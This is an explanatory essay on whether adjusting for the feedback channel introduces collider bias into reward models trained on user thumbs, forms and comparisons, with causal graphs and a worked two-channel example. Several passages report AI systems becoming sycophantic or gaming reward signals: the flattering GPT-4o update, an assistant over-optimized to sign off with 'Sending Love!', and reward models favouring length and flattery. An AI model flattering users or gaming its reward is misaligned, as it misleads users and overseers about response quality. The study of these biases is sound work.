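# Does adjusting for the feedback channel bias a reward model? Collider bias in human preference data

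## Reward models, feedback channels and colliders

Companies that run AI chat assistants ask users to judge the responses and use some of those judgements in training. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses based on the judgements, then use its scores to train the assistant. Users can often give their judgement in more than one way. Suppose a chat product puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every response and also offers a short written form. Most users who react at all click a thumb. A few fill in the form, and the forms are harsher than the clicks. The engineers want to train one reward model on both, and they wonder whether to control for which of the two a user picked, as an analyst might control for language or age. Such adjustments often remove a distortion, but they can also create one called collider bias, in which two unrelated things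 appear linked because the analyst has held fixed something that both of them influence.

Real products look much like this. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023. Users had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking one opened a text window with checkboxes. Users who regenerated a response were asked whether the second attempt was better, worse or the same. Amazon's Cloudscape design guidance, *Generative AI feedback*, places the text box behind the thumbs-down button, so under that design only dissatisfied users reach it.

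In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames several changes in combination and concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A click can also determine whether a conversation becomes training data. Anthropic does not by default train on its business customers' conversations, but it may do so when a customer sends feedback through the thumbs buttons.

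### How labels become a reward model

A rater is anyone whose judgement of a response is recorded, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The label is the recorded judgement, which can be an approval, a score, or a choice between two responses. The channel is the interface through which the rater gives the label.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. Engineers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number r(x,y), and fit that number to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired contests:

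P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) over all pairs, where y is the response that the rater chose. This term is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change the scores more than pairs it ranks correctly.

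*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. If 75 of 100 raters who compare the same two responses choose y, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(75/25), or about 1.10. If only 60 of the 100 recorded labels favour y, the gap shrinks to 0.41. The model is fitted only to the labels, so anything that changes the recorded share also changes the score, even if no rater's opinion has changed. The book therefore treats the score as a proxy that reflects whatever aspects of a response the annotator or the feedback system was using.

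This formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. If a generous rater would add an amount a to the score of any response, that amount cancels when the rater compares two responses, because (r(x,y) + a) − (r(x,y′) + a) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′).

A click on a single response offers no such protection. Engineers usually treat it as yes-or-no classification, with P(approval) = σ(s(x,y)) for some learned score s. A generous user turns s into s + a, and the a does not cancel. If one style of response appears mostly before generous users, the model can score that style too highly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a Meta project to train chat characters on production traffic, reports a version of this problem across tasks. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between tasks such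 as romantic role-play and image generation that a reward model could do well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the response. The project kept its thumbs-based models as an extra score for ranking candidate responses but did not train directly against them.

Both types of model can sit in one system. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one reward model on annotators' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and another on heart reactions from users of Meta's assistant. A user had to press and hold a response to leave a heart, and about 0.1 percent of messages received one. The researchers assembled a million examples, repeated the positive ones until they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart. (Raising the share from 0.1 to 10 percent adds roughly 4.7 to every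 score on the log-odds scale, which in principle leaves the ranking of responses alone.)

The classifier predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. When the researchers gave the score the largest weight they tried in training, hearts rose by 28 percent. They also reported that optimizing too hard for the score could produce a model that kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The classifier had learned what makes people press the heart, which overlaps with what makes a response good but is not the same.

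### What each channel records

Feedback channels include more than clicks and comparisons. The table draws on the interfaces described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and on a taxonomy from *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024).

| Channel | What the rater does | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Presses a thumb or a heart under one response | Approval or disapproval of that response |
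| Rating scale | Gives one response a score, often from 1 to 5 | A degree of approval, on the rater's own reading of the scale |
| Comparison | Chooses between two responses, sometimes with a strength of preference or a tie | Which response won, and perhaps by how much |
| Written comment | Ticks reasons or types free text | Reasons, which engineers must still translate into a number |
| Correction | Edits the response or supplies a better one | The new version beats the old one |
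| Silence | Nothing | No label, unless the engineers decide to count it as one |

Engineers often convert one kind of label into another before training. Lambert describes datasets that turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Engineers also commonly reduce an eight-point preference rating between two responses to a win or loss. Metz and colleagues suggest using a sentiment classifier to map written comments to −1, 0 or +1. After conversion, labels from different channels look alike in the training data, even though people gave the feedback in quite different ways.

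Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer, which matters more for the engineers' problem than the format of the label. The developer decides which responses a paid annotator judges, whereas users decide which ones to rate with an optional button. In the taxonomy's notation, requested feedback covers a distribution T of responses that the developer knows, while volunteered feedback covers a distribution T_H that people have selected. Metz and colleagues expect an optional thumb rating to signal a very good or very bad response more often than an answer to a direct question would.

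Missing feedback is the hardest entry in the table to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that it can mean tacit agreement. Han and colleagues labeled every response without a heart 0, whether the user disliked it or never thought of pressing anything. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and to click later, on the final answer. The reward models trained on thumbs therefore came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even though many of those users presumably didn't object to the question.

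It is less clear how much the interface itself alters the judgement. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and says few people have studied how small changes in it affect users.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Whether an adjustment helps depends on what causes what. A causal graph shows this by joining variables with arrows from cause to effect. It has no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. Both the arrows and the missing arrows represent assumptions, and Bashir and colleagues stress that data alone cannot prove them.

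Conditioning on a variable, or adjusting for it, means comparing only cases that have the same value of it. The engineers with the thumbs and the form would condition on the channel if they discarded the forms and trained on clicks, trained a separate model for each channel, told a single model which channel each label came from, or rescaled the labels until both channels had the same average. How conditioning changes an association depends on where the variable sits in the graph. Three arrangements of three variables cover the possibilities.

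In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the example of exercise, cholesterol and heart attacks. Exercise lowers cholesterol, and lower cholesterol reduces the risk of heart attacks. Among people with the same cholesterol, the part of the association between exercise and heart attacks that runs through cholesterol disappears. An analyst who adjusts for cholesterol when estimating the total benefit of exercise will therefore underestimate it.

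The second arrangement is the common cause, A ← B → C. Glymour's example uses data on kidney stones that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. Open surgery cleared 78.0 percent of cases and a newer, less invasive procedure cleared 82.6 percent, which seems to favour the newer one. However, surgery did better among both small stones (93.1 percent to 86.7) and large stones (73.0 percent to 68.8). Doctors had tended to give the newer procedure to patients with small stones, which clear more easily whatever the treatment. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of both the choice of treatment and the result, and conditioning on it removes the misleading part of the association. The engineers have something like this in mind when they propose to control for the channel.

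In a common effect, A → B ← C, the variable B is called a collider because two arrows meet at it. If nothing else connects A and C, they are unrelated, but conditioning on B makes them associated. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* points out that this sets the collider apart from the chain and the common cause, where conditioning on the middle variable makes the outer two independent.

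The classic case is Berkson's paradox, which the medical statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, one in ten has severe diabetes and, independently, one in ten has an inflamed gallbladder, so 100 people have both. The hospital admits everyone with either condition, plus 810 of the 8,100 people with neither, for other reasons such as broken legs. A researcher who studies only the patients finds that 100 of the 1,000 diabetics, or 10 percent, have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 900 of the 1,710 other patients, or 53 percent. Diabetes appears to protect the gallbladder, even though the rate in the town as a whole is 10 percent with or without diabetes.

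Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are associated in the ward only because every patient there was admitted for some reason. If a patient does not have diabetes, something else must have led to the admission, and an inflamed gallbladder is a likely cause. If the patient does have diabetes, that already explains the admission, and the chance of an inflamed gallbladder falls back to what it is for anyone in town. Among people in the town, there is no admission to explain, so knowing whether someone has diabetes doesn't change the chance that they have an inflamed gallbladder.

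An analyst can condition on a collider unintentionally, through the choice of data. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a hypothetical class of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which the example assumes are unrelated. Half the class reads the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no link. The other half, to save time, reads only the charts from the rheumatology clinic and concludes that gout might protect against arthritis. Similarly, a team that trains only on conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has conditioned on clicking, regardless of which variables are in its regression. Conditioning on any descendant of a collider can also link the collider's causes, according to the rules in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*. A researcher who studied only people with hospital bills would therefore run into Berkson's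 problem even without looking at admission records.

The usual statistical checks cannot distinguish a collider from a confounder. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, describe the common practice of adjusting for a variable if it is associated with both the exposure and the outcome and changes the estimate when included in the model. They show how this practice can fail, using the question of whether warming up prevents sports injuries, with previous injury as the candidate for adjustment. In their graph, motivated and aggressive teams have more past injuries and also differ in how faithfully they warm up. Contact sports also cause past injuries and raise the risk of new ones. Previous injury therefore passes all three checks, even though it is a common effect of motivation and contact sport. Adjusting for fatigue and tissue weakness is sufficient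 in that graph. Adding previous injury creates an association between motivation and contact sport, and through them an association between warming up and injury that is unrelated to whether warming up works.

The feedback channel could easily pass the same three checks. The forms are harsher than the clicks, some responses probably get more forms than others, and the scores will likely shift when the engineers add the channel to the model. All three could be true whether the channel is a confounder or a collider.

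Each of the engineers' labels comes with a prompt, a response, a rater and the channel the rater chose. The engineers want the reward model to give the difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′) that would result if the raters they care about had judged randomly assigned responses, all through the same channel. They can fit the model to the labels as they are, or condition on the channel first. Which approach comes closer to that difference, and when can conditioning produce a preference between y and y′ that the raters do not have?

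## When channel choice is a collider: the target and the graph

### The target preference

The engineers want to know about judgements that users mostly never made. A user who clicked a thumb under one response did not also fill in a form about it, and never saw the response that somebody else received. Statisticians describe these unobserved judgements using potential outcomes, which are the results that each possible treatment would produce for a person. Only one of them can be observed. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply this idea to reward models. They treat the prompt x and the two responses y and y′ as the treatment, and write L(x; y, y′) for the label that a rater would give on seeing them. The label is 1 if the rater would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′.

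Their notation has no place for the channel. Adding one gives L(x; y, y′; c), the label that the rater would give through channel c. The target preference is then

p(x, y, y′; c) = E[L(x; y, y′; c)]

where E is the average over the intended population of raters. In words, it is the average label that those raters would give if the platform assigned responses at random and everyone used channel c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in scores that the engineers want is log(p / (1 − p)). For clicks, a single response takes the place of the pair, and the engineers compare the average for y with the average for y′.

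The engineers have to choose the population and the channel themselves. Data can't determine whether the assistant should suit every user or only those who leave feedback, or whether a quick click reflects a user's opinion better than a careful comparison does.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adopt three standard assumptions that together let us substitute recorded labels for potential ones. Each assumption needs some care when raters can use several channels.

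- Consistency: the label in the data is the one that the rater would give to that prompt and pair. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, note that this fails when a treatment comes in several versions with different effects, such as different doses of a drug. If the same person would be harsher on a form than with a click, there is no single label for the pair until the engineers fix c.
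- Unconfoundedness: the texts that a rater happens to see are unrelated to the labels that the rater would give.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of reaching a rater. Every kind of rater must also have some chance of using channel c for every kind of response. Cloudscape's text box, which sits behind the thumbs-down button, breaks this rule because a satisfied user cannot reach it.

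The proof starts from unconfoundedness, which implies that the raters who saw a pair would give it the same average label as everyone else would. Consistency implies that the labels they would give are the ones they did give. The average recorded label for the pair therefore equals its average potential outcome. Positivity ensures that some raters saw the pair, so there are labels to average.

Text data can't satisfy positivity literally, since most prompts and responses occur only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker requirement that the data contain every combination of the features that affect the label, such as truthfulness or length. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, using labels that depended on truthfulness and instruction-following. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, the reward model predicted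 64.5 percent of labels correctly on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy on such pairs fell to 57.8 percent, while accuracy on new pairs that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent.

### An experiment on confounding

Of the assumptions, unconfoundedness is the one ordinary chat data are most likely to violate, because the same users write the prompts and judge the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels could wrongly predict that people in general like jargon.

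Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons. In one part of the data, raters asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmless one. Another research team had since added synthetic labels, so every pair was labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, in which the type of prompt matched the rater's objective between 50 and 100 percent of the time. The two are unrelated at 50 percent and always match at 100 percent, as in the original data.

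They trained three reward models, all of which used the rater's objective. The simplest took it as an extra input. The second fed a shared representation of the text into a separate output head for each objective. The third, called adversarial, also trained the shared representation so that another network could not recover the objective from it. The table gives their accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness, where guessing would score 50 percent.

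| Prompts matching the objective in training | Extra input | Separate heads | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matched pairs, accuracy rose over the same range, from 60.9 to 64.1 percent for the simplest model and from 66.3 to 68.4 percent for the adversarial one. A team that tested only on data like its training data would have seen an improvement.

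The rater's objective is a common cause of the prompt and the label, so conditioning on it was correct. At 100 percent, this was not enough because raters with each objective had judged only one type of prompt, and no architecture could supply the missing cases. Whether adjusting for a feedback channel helps depends on the causal graph, and the experiment cannot test this because it did not let raters choose a channel.

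### How to solve a graph

Six variables are enough for most purposes. X is the prompt and Y is the response. F is some feature of the response, such as a safety warning at the end. U is a trait of the rater, such as strictness. C is the feedback channel, including silence, meaning no feedback, and L is the label. The engineers want to estimate the effect of F on L. Strictness also affects the label, so every graph below contains F → L ← U, but the graphs differ in which variables have arrows into C.

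A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way the arrows point. The rules for chains, common causes and colliders also apply to longer paths, and a path is closed if it is closed at any one variable. According to *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022), a good adjustment closes every non-causal path between F and L, opens no new ones and leaves the causal paths alone.

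### The platform assigns the channel

Suppose the platform decides at random who sees a thumb and who sees a form. Then nothing points into C, and the graph is F → L ← U, plus C → L if the channel affects the label. Conditioning on C opens no path, so adjusting for it is harmless. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for a cause of the outcome can also make the estimate more precise. If the channel changes the label, comparing responses within channel c directly gives the target preference for c.

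The scores can still change when the engineers add the channel to the model. Suppose one response leads another by 1.00 on the log-odds scale among both clicks and forms, but approval is much more common among forms. Approval rises from 50 to 73 percent among clicks and from 95 to 98 percent among forms. If the channels are equally common, the gap in the pooled data is only 0.81. Both figures are unbiased, but they measure slightly different quantities, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging log-odds. Cinelli and colleagues' general remedy is to predict the outcome within each level of the control and then average the predictions.

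Platforms do not always assign channels at random. A company might have collected star ratings for last year's model and thumbs for this year's. The model version then influences both F and C, and if stars and thumbs produce different labels, an open path runs from F through the version and the channel to L. Here C is a confounder and the engineers should adjust for it, which they can do only if both channels contain responses with and without the feature.

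### The rater chooses before seeing the response

Some users always fill in the form, or turn on a side-by-side mode in the settings before they type anything. The choice reflects the person, so the graph gains an arrow from U to C:

C ← U → L ← F

If the platform also supplies the prompts and assigns responses at random, F is unrelated to strictness (U), both overall and within each channel. The only path between F and U runs through L, a collider that the analysis does not condition on, so adjusting for C is again harmless.

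Training on one channel alone is riskier, even though C is not a collider. *Invited Commentary* (2017), a note on selection bias without colliders, warns that conditioning on a factor unrelated to the exposure can cause bias when the exposure has a real effect. Suppose half of all users are strict, and a warning raises approval by 30 percentage points among strict users and by 10 among the rest, so the average effect is 20 points. If three quarters of the forms come from strict users, a model trained on forms will learn an effect of 25 points. The strict users' preference is real, but the forms give it more weight than it has in the intended population.

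When raters write their own prompts, the trait also affects the response, through U → X → F. Comparing responses to the same prompt would close that path, but a prompt usually appears only once, so the model has to learn from similar prompts written by different people. The channel can then play any of three roles.

The channel may be a confounder. People who switch on the side-by-side mode may save their harder questions for it, which gives C → X → F, and the mode may also change how they judge. Adjusting for the channel closes the path from F to L that runs through it.

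The channel may also be the middle of an M-shaped path. Suppose that experts ask different questions and prefer forms, while strict people, expert or not, also prefer forms and give lower labels. With U₁ for expertise and U₂ for strictness, the path is

F ← X ← U₁ → C ← U₂ → L

The path is closed until the engineers adjust for C. Among people who filled in a form, those who are not experts are more likely to be strict, so the experts' responses are rated more leniently than the others. This problem, known as M-bias, can arise even though the rater picked the channel before the response existed, so "adjust for anything that happened earlier" is not a safe rule.

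In the third case, the channel is a collider on the M-shaped path and also changes the label. The path F ← X ← U₁ → C → L stays open unless we adjust for C, but adjusting for C opens the M-shaped path. Cinelli and colleagues call this structure "damned if you do, damned if you don't", since we cannot tell from the graph alone which bias is larger.

Statisticians have argued about these cases for years. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum favoured adjusting for essentially everything measured before treatment, while Judea Pearl gave the M-shaped path as a counterexample. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) works out the biases for linear models and mostly favours adjusting, since M-bias tends to be small compared with confounding. It also considers hidden traits that are correlated, as expertise and strictness may well be. If only one of the two traits affects the middle variable,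 adjusting for that variable never makes the bias worse. This advice covers variables that precede the treatment, so it does not extend to a channel that users pick after reading.

### The rater chooses after reading the response

With optional buttons under a finished response, users can read first and then decide how to react. A warning might irritate someone enough to open the form, and a strict person might open it anyway. Two arrows now meet at the channel:

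F → C ← U → L

This path is closed unless the engineers adjust for C. If they do, the reward model can learn a preference that nobody has.

Suppose that no rater cares about warnings when judging a response, but that both warnings and strictness make people more likely to use the form. A form about a response without a warning probably came from a strict rater, while a form about a response with one is weaker evidence of strictness, because the warning may have prompted it. Among the forms, responses with warnings therefore have more lenient judges and get better labels. If the warning and the strictness each add a fixed amount to the chance of a form, the same happens among the clicks, because anyone who clicked despite a warning is more likely to be lenient. Warnings then appear to improve labels in both channels, although they don't affect any rater's label.

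The birth-weight paradox has the same graph. Cinelli and colleagues describe how smokers' babies had higher mortality than non-smokers' babies overall, but lower mortality among babies with low birth weight. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is small, there is some other cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which can be more dangerous than smoking.

Comparisons offer some protection against collider bias, because a rater's strictness cancels out when it lowers both scores equally and so has no arrow to the label, but a preference for one kind of response does not cancel out. For example, if people who dislike long answers are also more likely to comment on them than to click, the comparisons left in the click channel will overstate how popular long answers are.

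Assigning responses at random does not solve the problem either. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe a randomised civics class that aims to raise voter turnout. If the class works, students who are still uninterested in politics after taking it are unusually hard to reach, and probably poorer than uninterested students who never took it. Comparing these two groups could make the class appear to reduce turnout. Controlling for interest has created a difference in income between the groups, and the researchers may not have measured income. The resulting bias can be any size and go in either direction.

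Even researchers who run experiments often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 of them, or 46.7 percent, conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In nine of these, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected that variable. Shrier and Platt give a six-step procedure for checking a graph by hand. Its first step rules out any control variable that the exposure causes, and this excludes the channel.

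So far this graph has no channel effect. If the form itself makes people harsher, the graph also has a chain, F → C → L, in which warnings lead people to use the form and the form lowers their labels. The pooled data include this indirect effect, but the target preference does not, because it fixes the channel for everyone. Epidemiologists call the effect with the intermediate variable fixed a controlled direct effect. Adjusting for C would isolate it if nothing else affected both C and L. But strictness (U) affects both, so adjusting removes the indirect effect and also opens the path through U. Neither the pooled model nor the adjusted one therefore gives the target preference. The engineers would need to measure strictness and condition on it as well as C, or assign the channel themselves.

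### Satisfaction drives the channel

Users may also choose a channel because of how much they liked the response. With S for satisfaction, the arrows are

F → S ← U, with S → L and S → C

Satisfaction is now the collider, and the channel is one of its effects. Conditioning on the channel therefore partly conditions on satisfaction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which presents a general theory of learning from human feedback, argues that a person's choice of feedback type is itself evidence about what they want. On that view the channel is a second label, and treating it as a background variable discards some of that evidence.

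The exception in this graph is when F has no effect on anyone's satisfaction. The adjusted estimate is then correctly zero, because there is no path from F to L for the adjustment to open. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that adjusting in such a graph still gives a valid test of whether there is any effect, although it gets the size wrong. In their linear version, it shrinks a real effect towards zero. Satisfaction-driven choice therefore mostly makes a reward model understate preferences, whereas a direct arrow from the response to the channel can make it learn preferences that don't exist. If both arrows exist, the exception no longer applies.

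It also does not cover features that divide people. Suppose jokes delight half the raters, who approve, and annoy the other half, who disapprove. Without a joke, everyone is lukewarm and approves half the time, so overall approval is 50 percent either way. If the annoyed raters fill in a form 20 percent of the time, the lukewarm ones 10 percent and the delighted ones never, approval on the forms is zero for responses with jokes and 50 percent for those without. A model trained on the forms would learn that people dislike jokes.

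In the extreme case, an interface shows the form only after a thumbs-down, so the label determines the channel and every form records disapproval. Zhang's *Post-treatment conditioning* gives the parallel case of estimating the effect of education on income from a sample of only low earners, which excludes most of the variation in income that the analyst wanted to explain.

### Hidden ways to condition on the channel

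The engineers may adjust for the channel without ever deciding to. Several ordinary steps in building a reward model have that effect:

- Training on one channel. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* studies bias from exactly this kind of restriction, where an analysis keeps only one value of a two-valued collider.
- Telling the model which channel a label came from. A channel token in the input does this, and so do separate output heads, as in two of the models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained on rater objectives. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, went further and trained a separate reward model for each of six types of feedback before combining them in an ensemble. They used simulated feedback on tasks such as robot movement and driving, so no person was choosing a channel. With real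 users, the same design would condition on that choice.
- Normalising scores by channel. Subtracting each channel's average label removes all differences between channels, including any that arise because different responses attract different channels. The only association left between F and the label is the one within channels.
- Rebalancing. If forms make up 5 percent of the labels and the engineers resample them to 50 percent, a record's chance of entering the training set depends on its channel. Selection is then an effect of C, and it can partly open the same paths.
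- Dropping silent users. This excludes one value of C. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, make the same argument about health studies that lose participants, and object to the common assumption that selective participation distorts averages but hardly affects associations.

Leaving C out of the model therefore does not always avoid conditioning on it. With volunteered feedback, the engineers have no unconditioned estimate because most users gave no label. Counting silence as a zero only assumes a label for those users.

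Adjusting for a variable other than the channel can sometimes help. Suppose long responses stop people from scrolling down to the buttons, and this is the only way length affects who gives feedback. The path from length to the label runs through scrolling, the decision to respond, and strictness. Dropping users who gave no feedback opens this path. Adjusting for scrolling closes it again, provided strictness does not affect scrolling. Cinelli and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that a variable measured after treatment is not always a bad control.

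### Deciding by the time of the choice

The product's design usually shows when users can choose a channel, so timing is a practical place to start. Many products will have a mix of users, some who fill in forms from habit and others who do so only after a response annoys them. The arrow from F to C then still exists, but it is weaker than if everyone behaved like the second group. The table assumes that the engineers can account for silent users. If they have dropped those users, "do not adjust" means only that they should not condition any further.

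| When the channel is settled | What points into C | Whether to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response, by the platform at random | Nothing | Optional. Adjusting is safe and may improve precision. |
| By the platform, along with the model version or date | The version, which also affects F | Adjust if the channel changes labels and both channels contain both kinds of response. |
| Before the response, by the rater, with prompts and responses assigned at random | U | Optional, but do not train on one channel unless its users are the intended population. |
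| Before the response, by a rater who writes the prompts | U, and perhaps a second trait that affects the prompt | Often worth adjusting, though M-bias is possible. Compare the results with and without C. |
| After reading the response | F and U | Do not adjust if the channel leaves labels unchanged. If it changes them, neither model gives the target preference without data on U or an assigned channel. |
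| After forming an opinion of the response | S, which F and U both affect | Do not adjust to estimate the size of a preference. |

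## A worked example with two channels and two kinds of rater

Suppose a platform collects 4,000 ratings. Half of the responses are short and half are detailed. Half of the raters are experts in the subject and half are novices. The platform assigns responses at random, so each of the four combinations of rater and response receives 1,000 ratings. All the numbers are invented.

After reading a response, every rater gives a yes-or-no verdict, either by clicking a thumb or by ticking a box on a form, and would give the same verdict through either channel. Experts approve of 40 percent of responses and novices approve of 80 percent, whether the responses are detailed or short. The target preference between detailed and short responses is therefore zero.

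The choice of channel depends on both the rater and the response. Novices use the form for 10 percent of short responses and 50 percent of detailed ones, perhaps because a longer text gives them more to comment on. Experts use it for 50 percent of short responses and 90 percent of detailed ones.

| Rater | Response | Forms | Approvals on forms | Clicks | Approvals by click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
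| Novice | Short | 100 | 80 | 900 | 720 |
| Novice | Detailed | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Expert | Short | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Expert | Detailed | 900 | 360 | 100 | 40 |

The engineers do not know who is an expert, so they see only the totals.

| Data | Short | Detailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1,200 of 2,000 (60.0%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60.0%) | 0 points |
| Forms | 280 of 600 (46.7%) | 760 of 1,400 (54.3%) | 7.6 points |
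| Clicks | 920 of 1,400 (65.7%) | 440 of 600 (73.3%) | 7.6 points |

No rater cares about length, and the pooled data correctly show no advantage for detailed responses. When the engineers separate the channels, however, detailed responses lead by 7.6 points in both.

The rows for the separate channels are misleading, even though they agree on the size of the preference and the pooled data appear to have hidden it. The kidney stone data had the same pattern, with surgery doing better for both small and large stones but worse overall, and there the subgroup results were right. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, attributes the confusion over such reversals, known as Simpson's paradox, to ignoring the difference between common causes and common effects. Stone size influenced the choice of treatment, whereas here the length of the response influences the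 choice of channel. The engineers could not determine which case they are in by collecting more ratings, since ten times as many would produce the same gap with a smaller margin of error.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap comes from who filled in the forms. Novices rarely use the form for a short response, so experts wrote 500 of the 600 forms about short responses, or 83 percent. Many more novices use it for detailed responses, and the experts' share falls to 900 of 1,400, or 64 percent. The raters of detailed responses are therefore a more lenient group. The experts' share of clicks also falls, from 36 percent for short responses to 17 percent for detailed ones.

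In both channels, the experts' share is 19 points lower for detailed responses, and experts' approval rate is 40 points lower than novices'. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.19 × 0.40 = 0.076, which is the whole gap. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) proves that this multiplication works whenever the feature, trait, channel and label are all binary and the graph has this shape.

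They also derive the association between length and expertise within a channel. If p is the probability of using the form, the odds ratio between the two among the forms is

(p for novices, short × p for experts, detailed) / (p for novices, detailed × p for experts, short)

This comes to (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.36. The table gives the same value, since the odds that an expert wrote the form are 5 to 1 for a short response and 1.8 to 1 for a detailed one, and 1.8 / 5 = 0.36. Replacing each probability with the probability of a click gives the ratio for clicks, which happens to be 0.36 as well.

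The engineers can't defend the 7.6 points as the taste of a narrower audience, because the forms don't accurately describe even the people who fill them in. Experts who used the form approved of 40 percent of responses of either length, and novices who used it approved of 80 percent. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that an estimate with collider bias describes no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data.

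If the engineers recorded expertise, they could compare experts with experts and novices with novices, and the gap would disappear in both channels. They could also reweight the records to correct for the uneven use of the form.

### What the reward model learns

On the log-odds scale that a reward model uses, the false preference is 0.31 among the forms and 0.36 among the clicks. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these to predicted chances of 58 and 59 percent that a detailed response beats a short one. A system trained to raise its score would then be rewarded for writing longer answers, even though no rater would be happier with them.

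Three of the ordinary steps that condition on the channel produce this result in slightly different ways. Training on only forms or only clicks gives the gap in that channel. A single model that receives the channel as an input can learn that forms are harsher overall, and it attributes the remaining difference to length. In a linear regression of approval on length and channel, the coefficient on length is 7.6 points.

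Average approval is 52 percent on the forms and 68 percent among the clicks. If the engineers normalise the labels by subtracting these averages, and then compare all detailed responses with all short ones, the gap shrinks to 6.4 points. It shrinks because they have removed the channel average from the labels but not from length. Detailed responses make up 70 percent of the forms and only 30 percent of the clicks, so subtracting the averages also removes part of the difference between detailed and short responses.

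Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Common Errors*, warn finance researchers that this shortcut, subtracting group averages from the outcome alone, gives inconsistent estimates, meaning that the error remains however large the sample. They recommend fixed effects, which give each group its own intercept. Here, following that advice would move the engineers' estimate from 6.4 points to 7.6, further from the true value of zero. Fixed effects adjust for the channel more thoroughly, which helps only if the engineers should adjust for the channel.

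The situation is worse if raters who don't fill in the form give no feedback at all. Suppose everyone in the click columns had closed the window without reacting. The engineers would have 2,000 forms showing a 7.6-point preference for detail, and no pooled row to compare it with.

Routine validation may not reveal the problem. In a small study for the *CharacterFlywheel* project, scores that predicted thumbs-up clicks correlated highly with the main preference reward model and gave similar win rates between versions. Yet the scores had biases that kept the project from training on them directly. Those biases have other causes, such as users clicking at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

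### When one channel is unbiased

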